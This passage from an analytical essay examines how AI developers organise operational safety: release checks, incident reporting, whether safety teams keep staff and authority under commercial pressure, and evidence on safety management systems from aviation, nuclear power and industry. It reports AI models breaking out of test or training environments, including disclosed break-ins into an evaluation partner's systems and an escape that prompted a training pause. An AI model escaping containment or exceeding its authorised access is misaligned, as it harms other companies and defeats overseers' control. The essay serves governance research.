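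Specialists would not have to approve every change by hand, a practice that DORA's surveys linked to poorer performance. Most of the measures in the table are automatic checks or gradual releases, which specialists could build once and let product teams use. Gradual releases do delay changes, though, and a one-week trial that is acceptable for a new model can be too long for an urgent repair. The rules therefore need an exception for emergencies, and someone has to prevent people from overusing it.

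### Comparing causes across companies

A handful of public lapses at three companies can't show whether specialists or researchers prevent more lapses. Companies that explain their mistakes in detail, as Anthropic and OpenAI did, also look worse than those that say nothing, and the public never hears about the bad updates that somebody stopped.

Developers could remedy this by publishing the causes of their incidents in a common form. For each incident, they could state which change set it off, who approved the change, which tests ran, who first noticed a problem, who had the authority to reverse the change, and how long each step took. They would also need to record whether staff already knew about the hazard. Two outside readers could then independently judge whether the company had lacked knowledge, a procedure, an owner or time. If they often disagreed, the categories would be too vague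 to support any conclusion.

Existing records contain only part of this information. Anthropic posts timestamped notices while it investigates a fault, and its engineers sometimes explain the cause afterwards. The OECD's database labels incidents by categories such as industry, type of harm and business function. Those labels can show that a test environment caused harm, but not whether anyone was responsible for checking it.

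Researchers would also need to know how many changes each company made. Suppose 2% of changes cause an incident at companies without release specialists, and 1% at companies with them. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need about 2,300 changes from each group of companies. A company that makes ten changes a day would reach that number in about eight months, so the larger developers probably already have the data.

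Even then, companies that employ specialists may differ in other ways, such as having more money or older systems. A comparison within one company would be more convincing. A developer could introduce release specialists in half of its product teams, chosen at random, and in the rest six months later. It could do the same with researchers who join release teams. It could then compare how many bad changes each arrangement stopped and how long those that got through stayed live.

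Anthropic could provide some evidence sooner. In April 2026 it promised to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt. If it published how many changes failed, and how many passed but later had to be reversed, outsiders could see how much of the problem better tests can solve without changing who runs the releases.

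## Whether a safety function keeps its staff and authority under commercial pressure

Release specialists and safety researchers can prevent harm only while their company employs them and listens to them. Supporters of a separate safety function expect its own head and budget to protect it when a deadline approaches. But a separate team can also be easy to cut, because a chief executive can close it without disturbing any product. Safety staff spread across product teams are harder to remove in one decision, but their managers can gradually give them other work, and few people outside those teams would notice.

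### Three teams that OpenAI closed

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a research team led by Jan Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The team had four years to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by that date, spread over the four years.

That was a share of a fixed amount, so it would become a smaller part of OpenAI's total computing power as the company grew. If the total tripled every year, the team's part would fall to less than 7% after one year and about 2% after two. The team apparently did not get even that amount. In May 2024 *Fortune* reported, citing people who knew the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power.

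Sutskever and Leike resigned that month. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team and said it was integrating the work more deeply into its research. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do.

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, led by Miles Brundage, advised on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most work as well as people. In October 2024 Brundage announced that he was leaving to publish more freely and work independently of the industry, and OpenAI moved his staff to other teams. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI, and that OpenAI's leaders would probably not dispute this. OpenAI said it fully supported his decision to leave.

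OpenAI created its Mission Alignment team in September 2024, under Joshua Achiam, to keep the company's work and culture in line with its stated mission of benefiting humanity. The newsletter *Platformer* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the six- or seven-person team. Achiam stayed as "chief futurist" to study how AI will change the world. OpenAI called the change a routine reorganisation and described the team as a support function that had helped staff and the public understand the mission.

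Superalignment did research, and the other two teams mainly advised and explained. None of them could hold back a release, and none monitored models or answered alerts, so ChatGPT ran as usual after each one closed. An operations department would be harder to close because someone else would have to take over its alerts that night. A company could still weaken it by leaving vacancies on the rota unfilled, which would attract less attention than closing a named team.

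Sutskever, one of Superalignment's leaders, also sat on OpenAI's board for the team's first few months. He lost his seat after he and other directors dismissed Altman in November 2023. Altman returned within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The directors had the legal power to remove him, but they could not sustain that decision when employees were ready to follow him to another company.

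OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which dates from December 2023, outlasted all three teams. This may be because the group has a regular role in release decisions, even though the chief executive can overrule it. One surviving committee is weak evidence, but the explanation fits the three closures, since OpenAI never had to wait for any of those teams before making a decision.

### Boeing's new reporting line

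Boeing created a safety organisation in 2019 and kept it. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft had crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond correctly within about four seconds. A US House of Representatives committee found in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic.

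Before the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing's engineers reported first to the business managers of each aircraft programme, who had cost and delivery targets, and second to the company's chief engineer. Some engineers also approved designs on behalf of the FAA. In a 2016 internal survey obtained by a House committee, 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure in that work.

In September 2019, on the advice of a board committee, Boeing changed its reporting lines so that all engineers would report to the chief engineer, who reported to the chief executive. The head of the new safety organisation would report both to the chief engineer and to a permanent safety committee of the board. Andrew Hopkins recommends a similar structure after studying BP.

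In January 2024, a door plug blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 minutes after take-off. Everyone survived. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so that others could repair rivets, and the aircraft left without the four bolts that hold the plug in place. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), nobody had recorded the opening, so no inspector knew to check it. The only member of the factory's 24-person door team who had opened such a plug before was on holiday.

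The 2019 reform had changed who managed the engineers, but the mechanics who worked on the door plug still belonged to the production side of the company. The NTSB blamed Boeing's training, guidance and oversight of factory staff, so the missing bolts were not the result of engineers lacking independence.

After the crashes, Congress ordered an expert panel to examine Boeing's safety management and the Boeing engineers who act for the FAA. The panel published its findings in February 2024, having done nearly all its work before the door plug failed. It judged that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation by reorganising the management of those engineers, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that decide who is furloughed in a downturn. The panel also found a disconnect between senior managers and other staff over safety culture,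 and that many employees did not understand their part in the safety management system.

The reform therefore gave safety concerns a route to the board and weakened programme managers' control over engineers' careers. It left some ways to punish engineers and changed little on the factory floor. The door plug blowout alone doesn't show that the reform failed, because it may have stopped design faults that the public never heard about.

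The 2019 announcement gave the safety organisation no power over how fast Boeing built aircraft. The firmest restraint on production pressure came from outside the company, when the FAA limited 737 MAX production to 38 a month after the door plug failed. The FAA did not raise the limit until October 2025.

### Anthropic's transfers of staff

Anthropic moved large numbers of people to safety work twice in 2026. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the first move, in April, when the security team led an effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before its members went back, and most had done so by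 early summer.

This mostly operational work reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems holding model weights, and it made the computing clusters block outgoing traffic by default. But Anthropic acknowledges that the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Nobody had assigned the extra engineers to cover evaluations, and the three break-ins by Claude that the company disclosed in July happened in an outside evaluation partner's environment.

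The same account shows how too few staff can weaken a control. By spring, Anthropic was producing reinforcement learning environments (the tasks and scoring rules on which a model trains) faster than it could vet them. Automated checks flagged suspect environments, but a person had to judge each one. Suppose the checks flag 60 environments a day and reviewers can judge only 50. After a month, 300 are waiting, and a tired reviewer has a reason to dismiss the doubtful ones. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed warnings as false alarms. In April it froze all changes to these environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them.

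Anthropic announced the second transfer on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive rejected a halt to AI development but argued that companies must slow down enough to handle its risks. Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The delay of at least six weeks was meant to give staff time to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

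Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that more than 100 technical employees are moving from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running trained models) to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Dozens of others had already made a similar move for an indefinite period. Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees, according to Nolan (2026) in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, so the new transfer involves about 2% of the company, but a larger share of the teams losing staff.

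These employees will do both research and operations. Alignment is mainly research, security and monitoring are mainly operations, and Anthropic's Safeguards team does both. The announced total is not broken down by these four areas, so it does not show whether more people will be on a night rota. One clearly operational project is replacing outside suppliers' software with Anthropic's own code, which Deutscher (2026) mentions in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*. Cathedral had entered Anthropic's systems through suppliers' software a month earlier.

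The distinction affects how long the company needs these people. An engineer can rebuild a test environment in two months and then return to model training. Monitoring and incident response are ongoing, so a temporary transfer leaves a vacancy when it ends. The delay also makes it easier to lend staff now, because some pretraining engineers have less to do until January, but the run's managers will want them back once it starts.

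Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the delay slows Anthropic's work. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably speak out if such a public claim were false. According to Rojas, Amodei acknowledges that smaller experiments are continuing and will recover some of the lost time. Amodei also says Anthropic will extend the delay if safety and security have not improved enough by January.

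A smaller commitment may last longer. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable models. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require more than 60 days. A fixed waiting period means safety staff don't have to argue for a delay with each new model, but Anthropic calls the rule experimental and could drop it.

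### OpenAI's pauses and a postponed release

Altman and Brockman published a post a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared. Deutscher reads it as describing a similar delay to OpenAI's next flagship model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, says it refers to September's pause in training and testing, which OpenAI says came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI paused after a model escaped its training environment, whereas Anthropic acted without an incident. Neither Deutscher nor Constantin mentions OpenAI moving staff to safety work.

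OpenAI did postpone the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra that month, after its researchers raised concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

This is good evidence that safety staff still had influence after July, when OpenAI placed them under a research leader. It is weaker evidence that they had authority, because Altman was already calling for a slowdown and Brockman was due at a White House meeting with other AI executives the next day. A delay that the head of safety wanted but the chief executive did not would be a harder test of their authority.

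Money was already a concern when OpenAI first paused training, in August. The Chinese business news service Yicai reported that OpenAI's revenue had grown 18% between the first and second quarters, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Some shareholders were disappointed. Heath (2026) suspected that the stock market would have reacted strongly if OpenAI had been publicly traded.

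### Anthropic's investors and founders

Anthropic now has public shareholders. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company raised $81 billion and began trading on 19 November, eleven days before it announced the delay.

Anthropic's investors have little formal power to force faster releases. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares, explains that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, generally elects a majority of the directors. The seven founders' company holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose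 of developing AI responsibly.

These arrangements protect the company's leaders from shareholders, but they do not stop those leaders from cutting a safety team's staff or authority. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He thinks the trust serves good governance more than AI safety.

Anthropic warns investors in the filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. But by Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Safety staff who wanted to slow that work would be opposing the company's main source of future income. He also puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly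 $800 billion, about six times the $131 billion it has on hand. Founders with a majority of votes can ignore an impatient shareholder, but they still have to find the money to meet those commitments.

Mowshowitz also concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. Five weeks later, Anthropic announced a delay on its own. Its position had already changed in August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes Anthropic as insisting in the middle of that month that its safety measures made a slowdown unnecessary. By the end of the month, the company said it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Both changes favoured caution, but Anthropic made them quickly and could also reverse them.

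### What would make the authority last

A safety function needs money that other managers cannot take, the power to stop work, and a way to reach the board. Any of these can be ineffective. Superalignment was promised computing power but apparently could not enforce the promise, and Boeing's safety organisation reached the board but had little control over the factory.

Banking law offers one way to strengthen the protection. In the European Union, a bank may not remove its head of risk management without prior approval from the directors who supervise its executives. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, says a bank should generally disclose such a removal publicly. An AI developer could apply both rules to its head of operational safety, and also require board approval for any cut to that person's staff or computing budget. The board might still agree to the cut,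 but it would have to hear the objections first.

The power to stop work is more likely to survive if the company uses it routinely. When a training run cannot begin without a safety leader's signature, that leader takes part in every run, and colleagues plan for the sign-off. A leader who has only an emergency veto may go a year without using it and then have to justify it to colleagues who have forgotten it exists.

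Companies publish little that would let outsiders judge any of this. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks, without giving the fraction. The figure of about 200 safety staff at OpenAI emerged from a court case. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* is more precise about finished projects. In February 2026 the company set a goal of matching its bug bounty participants at finding weaknesses in its defences against chemical and biological misuse. It recorded meeting the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. Incident response, unlike such a project, has no end date, so outsiders need companies to publish figures on it every quarter in the same form.

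| Source of authority | Figures to publish | What they would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Permanent posts, temporary transfers and vacancies, with research and operations counted separately | Whether people stay after the publicity has passed |
| Budget | Computing power promised to safety work and the amount it used, as shares of the company's current total | Whether safety work keeps pace with growth |
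| Stop power | Requests to pause or delay work, who made them, how many succeeded and who overruled the rest | Whether safety leaders can win a disagreement |
| Access to the board | Meetings with directors without other executives present, and any removal of a safety leader | Whether directors hear bad news directly |
| Night cover | Shifts without a qualified person, and the time staff took to answer alerts | Whether the operation has enough people |

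A company could raise its safety staff figures by relabelling ordinary security engineers as safety staff, so the definitions would have to stay the same from year to year. If a company reports no overruled stop requests, its executives might respect the safety team, or the team might have given up making them.

Someone outside the company would have to check the published figures. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that sets AI safety standards, told Fortune (2026) that developers need "predictable, verifiable pacing" in place of one-off decisions to slow down. In his essay, Amodei calls for a law that would place independent evaluators inside companies with the same access as employees. These evaluators could compare the figures with payroll records and computing logs. At Anthropic, they could start by checking in the summer of 2027 how many of the 100 engineers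 are still doing safety work, and whether anyone replaced those who went back.

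## Whether formal safety management prevents accidents

Counting safety staff is useful only if their work prevents accidents. People who want operational safety to have a separate owner often point to industries that require a safety management system (SMS), which includes policies, risk controls, checks and training. Companies that adopt these systems tend to have fewer workplace injuries than similar companies without them, though the difference disappears in some studies. There is much less evidence on whether they prevent rare disasters, and nobody appears to have published a comparable study of AI developers.

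### Two reviews of the evidence

Robson, Clarke and colleagues (2005), in *The Effectiveness of Occupational Health and Safety Management Systems*, screened 4,807 records and found nine studies good enough to use. Their 2007 journal article, *Effectiveness of occupational health and safety management system interventions*, included 13 studies, only one of which was high quality. Most of the 13 had favourable results, a few found no effect, and none found harm.

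One of the better comparisons came from Ontario, which tightened its workplace safety law at the end of the 1970s. Accidents that led to lost working time fell by about 18% in manufacturing but did not fall significantly in shops, where important parts of the law did not apply. Other changes during the same years could have contributed to the fall. Robson and colleagues also suspected that journals were more likely to publish favourable results, and they concluded that the evidence was too weak to recommend for or against formal safety management systems.

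The Australian Transport Safety Bureau commissioned a second review, *A systematic review of the effectiveness of safety management systems* (Thomas, 2012), after Australia began requiring these systems in its aviation, marine and rail rules. The review began with 2,009 articles and kept 37, of which 23 concerned ordinary workplace injuries and 14 systems meant to prevent rare, severe accidents.

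Eighteen of the 37 studies relied entirely on survey answers about safety. An employee who likes her company may rate both its safety management and its safety record highly, so the two can appear linked even if the safety management system prevented no accidents. The studies with objective measures were mostly favourable, but they disagreed about which parts of a safety management system mattered.

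Only one of the 37 studies was a randomised trial. It covered 15 manufacturing sites and found that a new programme improved safety management, for example by involving workers more. It did not report whether fewer workers were hurt.

Thomas writes in the opening summary that a safety management system (SMS) "does appear to reduce accidents", but concedes in the discussion that research cannot yet adequately answer whether it does. The discussion is more reliable, especially for severe accidents.

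### Newer studies of workplace injuries

Later researchers had more data and often better methods. Several matched each certified company with a similar uncertified one and compared how their injury rates changed. Suppose certified companies go from ten injuries per 1,000 workers to six, while their matches go from ten to eight. The estimated effect of certification is then the difference between eight and six, a 25% reduction, rather than the full 40% fall.

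*Does having a certified occupational health and safety management system lead to …* (Macpherson and McLeod, 2026) examines Canada's Certificate of Recognition (COR), which can lower an employer's insurance premiums. *Employers certified by COR programs have greater reduction in injury rates* (Institute for Work & Health, 2019) describes research on the same certificate. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) and *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) examine OHSAS 18001, an international standard. *The consequences of ISO 45001* (Joo and Baek, 2023) examines the standard that replaced OHSAS 18001.

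| Study | Workplaces compared | Result for certified workplaces |
|---|---|---|
| Macpherson and McLeod | 346 certified and 310 similar firms in Ontario, 2009–2020 | Lost-time injury rate fell 28% further; no effect outside construction |
| Institute for Work & Health | Firms in British Columbia and Alberta, 2001–2016 | Lost-time injury rate fell 12–14% further |
| Viswanathan and colleagues | US workplaces, 1995–2016 | 20% fewer injuries and illnesses |
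| Joo and Baek | Matched pairs of Korean workplaces, 2021 survey | No significant difference in injuries or deaths |
| Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues | 1,898 certified and 3,249 uncertified Spanish firms | Only a loose link with fewer accidents |

Companies choose whether to seek certification, which can bias the results in either direction. In the United States, workplaces that were already safer tended to apply, while in Spain certification was more common in dangerous industries. The certified Spanish firms had fewer minor accidents (54 per 1,000 employees against 62) but more deaths (about 0.6 per 1,000 against 0.05). Certification almost certainly did not cause those deaths, so a comparison that does not match similar firms can be very misleading.

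Employers can also change how they record an injury. In the Canadian studies, injuries that led to time off work fell, but other injuries stayed level. A company that brings an injured worker straight back on light duties moves the case into the second category without making anyone safer. Such reclassification probably does not explain the whole effect, because Macpherson and McLeod found that high-impact injuries fell 20% further at certified firms, and in the US study, cases involving a job transfer or restricted duties fell by 24%.

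A well-run SMS therefore probably prevents a modest share of ordinary injuries, at least in some industries. The benefit may be larger in complicated operations. *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell et al., 2014) studied 211 US manufacturers and found greater safety gains where operations were more complex and more tightly coupled, meaning that a problem in one part spreads quickly to others. A large AI developer's operations are also complex and tightly coupled.

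### Why rare accidents are hard to study

A study can detect a reduction in sprains and fractures because these injuries are common. If sites average *a* accidents a year without a safety management system and *b* with one, a study needs roughly 7.85 × (*a* + *b*) / (*a* − *b*)² years of operation in each group, added up over all the sites, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

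A study comparing sites with and without a safety management system (SMS) would need about 120 site-years per group to detect a drop in lost-time injuries from 3 to 2.4 per site per year. Sixty sites in each group would provide that in two years. Detecting a drop in the yearly chance of a major accident from 1% to 0.5% would take about 4,700 site-years per group, which is more than 900 years with five AI developers in each group.

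The evidence suggests that ordinary injury rates are a poor substitute for major accident rates. Thomas found only four studies that compared aspects of safety management with objective records in industries prone to rare, severe accidents. In one US study, workplace injury rates were only weakly related to major chemical accidents. In a European study, scores on a standard safety audit did not predict leaks of hazardous substances. BP's managers at Texas City mistakenly took a falling injury rate as evidence that an explosion was unlikely.

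A safety management system (SMS) may prevent disasters even though this hasn't been proved. Thomas recalls the old joke that nobody has run a randomised trial of parachutes, which are sensible to use without one. Investigating an accident to prevent a repeat is also sensible without a trial, but this argument is much weaker for filling in a weekly form.

### Safety work and the safety of work

*Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) distinguishes what an organisation does in the name of safety from whether people are safe. Safety work includes audits, forms, meetings and reports. The safety of work is the prevention of harm, and depends on factors such as people's tools and how they do the job. Safety work may improve the safety of work, but it also helps a company convince regulators, customers and itself that it is doing enough.

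Because the safety of work is hard to measure, companies often use evidence of safety work as a substitute. In *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety* (2020), a talk to Australian inspectors, Provan mentions a 26-page document on how to spray weeds with a non-toxic product. An inspector can confirm that the document exists much more easily than they can find out whether it changes what anyone does.

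Safety specialists can spend most of their time on this kind of work. *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) drew on monthly interviews with 12 specialists over six months and more than 240 hours of observation. It found no significant body of work aimed directly at reducing risks to workers. The specialists often could not state the purpose of a task, and line managers' objectives took priority over their advice. Twelve people are too few to represent a profession, but a new safety department at an AI developer could easily turn out the same way.

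Safety work also accumulates. *Safety clutter* (Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies add tasks after an accident or at a client's demand but have no similar prompt to remove them. One participant in *Decluttering Safety* (Lim, Lingard and colleagues, 2025) worked for a company that could track its vehicles in real time but still made drivers fill in a form about each journey. Another described a safety document so long that nobody read it, so the company added a card to do the same job.

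*Should We Cut the Cards?* (2022) tested a card on which construction workers write down hazards before starting a task. On one large project, researchers compared periods when the card was compulsory, optional and banned. They found no evidence that it improved planning or made workers more alert. Many workers thought the card was useful for other people but not for themselves.

An AI developer could create clutter by requiring researchers to write a long safety argument before every training run. If they copied most of it from the previous run, reviewers would receive a complete document but learn little about the new model.

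### The defenders' reply

Supporters of formal safety management can point to evidence that some of it is associated with fewer injuries. Certified construction firms in British Columbia that scored 96% or more on their audits had lower injury rates than those that barely passed with 80%. According to the Institute for Work & Health, six of the audit's 14 parts accounted for most of the difference, especially those on investigating incidents and controlling hazards. This supports keeping the parts of a safety management system closest to the work and questioning the rest.

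Supporters of formal safety management also cite whole industries. *Culture follows structure*, by HSSIB, England's investigator of health service safety, credits aviation, nuclear power and rail with transformative reductions in harm after they built safety management into their formal structures. The timing fits aviation imperfectly, because a joint industry and government team calculated that US airlines cut the risk of death by 83% between 1998 and 2008, years before the FAA required them to have a safety management system. Supporters can answer that airlines were already using many of its elements, such as confidential reporting and analysis of flight data.

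Removing safety work carries its own risk, because some practices that seem useless may protect people. Lim and colleagues note that nobody has properly tested what happens when companies drop such practices. Some critics of paperwork prefer Safety-II, which studies how everyday work succeeds as well as how it fails. *The Emperor has no clothes* (2022) criticises Safety-II and contrasts its acceptance of work close to the limits of failure with the older principle of keeping several barriers between a hazard and harm. An AI developer that tests dangerous models has good reason to want several barriers.

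Having a safety management system (SMS) does not guarantee that an organization will use it well. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau is studying common deficiencies in airlines' systems because several recent investigations found significant problems with how airlines set them up and used them (*Safety study into the limitations in the application of safety management systems*).

### Whether the results apply to AI

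An airline flies the same types of aircraft thousands of times, so its list of hazards stays useful for years. An AI developer may replace a model within months, and the new model may behave in ways the old list doesn't cover. Aviation has the same problem when its technology changes. The National Academies note that even fairly small changes to sound aircraft have had unexpected results, as when some batteries overheated after Boeing switched to more powerful lithium-ion ones. They warn that a major change can leave gaps in knowledge that nobody can detect until the technology is in use.

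Much of the work at an AI developer is repetitive, however. Staff set up test environments, grant access, publish updates and answer alerts for every model. They could have listed an open internet connection or an unexpected file in a release as a hazard years ago. The evidence from other industries is most relevant to these tasks and least relevant to predicting how a new model will behave.

Some safety engineers think developers overstate how different AI is. Heidy Khlaaf, who has assessed software for nuclear plants, argued in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) that developers confuse safety with whether a model follows people's intentions. She proposed that they first define the conditions in which a system is meant to work, known in automated driving as its operational design domain, so that engineers can then list the harms that could occur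 there.

This partly answers the objection that nobody can list all of a new model's behaviours. A model under test reaching another company's computers is a hazard however it gets there, and engineers can build barriers against that without predicting the method. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, by Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology, similarly argues that safety is a property of the whole system, including its users and managers, so testing the model alone cannot establish it.

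Khlaaf and Dobbe's approach suits a test environment, which has clear boundaries, better than it suits a chatbot that people use for almost anything. A chatbot's operational design domain would have to be either very broad or narrower than its actual use. They argue mainly from engineering principles and experience in other industries. Nobody has measured whether AI developers that use these methods have fewer incidents.

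### Shared standards in nuclear power

US nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Each company had a reason to care about the others' safety, because another accident anywhere could have closed the whole industry. INPO sends teams, including staff from other companies, to inspect each plant about every two years. It keeps its reports confidential but shares the grades with the companies' chief executives, and the industry's insurer considers the grades when setting premiums.

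As US nuclear reactors became safer, they evidently also produced electricity more steadily. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000, while the reactors' output rose from 56% of their maximum to 88%.

It is harder to say how much of this INPO caused. Every US nuclear operator joined, so there is no comparison group. The federal regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and staff became more experienced. Even the absence of another meltdown is only weak evidence that the risk fell. Water-cooled power reactors in the United States had run for roughly 500 reactor-years before the accident and have run for more than 4,000 since. If the risk per reactor-year had never changed, a single meltdown would still have had roughly a one in ten chance of happening in the early period.

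INPO's peer pressure also has limits. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect, until the regulator closed the plant in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large cavity into the reactor's lid, although INPO had been inspecting the plant for two decades.

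In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) say industry bodies were key to safety in aviation and nuclear power, and recommend that AI's Frontier Model Forum learn from those bodies. AI developers could share standards for test environments and alerts without revealing how they train models. But US power companies in 1979 mostly had regional monopolies, so they didn't lose customers by helping each other. AI developers compete directly, and US regulators can't close one as easily as they can close a nuclear plant.

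### A trial among AI developers

When a law covers only some companies, as Ontario's did, researchers can easily compare them with the rest. California reserves its heavier duties for developers above a revenue threshold, so researchers could compare developers on either side of it. There are few of these developers, though, and the larger ones also have more staff and more capable models, which could confound the comparison.

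A randomised trial would be more informative. Several developers could each list the teams that run dangerous tests and draw lots to decide which adopt a full safety management system now and which adopt it nine months later. The system would include a named owner, a hazard analysis before each test environment opens, and regular drills. Teams that share computers would have to start together, because otherwise a repair by one team would also protect those still waiting and hide the system's effect.

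The trial should test whether the environments are closed, rather than count signed forms certifying that they are. Outside inspectors who don't know which teams have started using the SMS could try to reach the internet from each environment. If they succeeded in 10% of environments under the old arrangements and the SMS halved that rate, the trial would need about 430 environments in each group to detect the difference, or perhaps three times as many if each team tends to repeat its mistakes.

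Researchers could also record how many hours each team spends on the system. If a form takes a lot of time and seems to prevent nothing, half the teams could stop using it for three months, much as the construction project did with its cards. Developers should limit such experiments to controls that have a backup.

The number of open routes to the internet would be a better substitute measure than the number of sprained ankles at a refinery, because a model needs such a route to break into another company's systems. Halving the number of open routes might still prevent far fewer than half of the break-ins, since a model can keep searching until it finds a remaining one.
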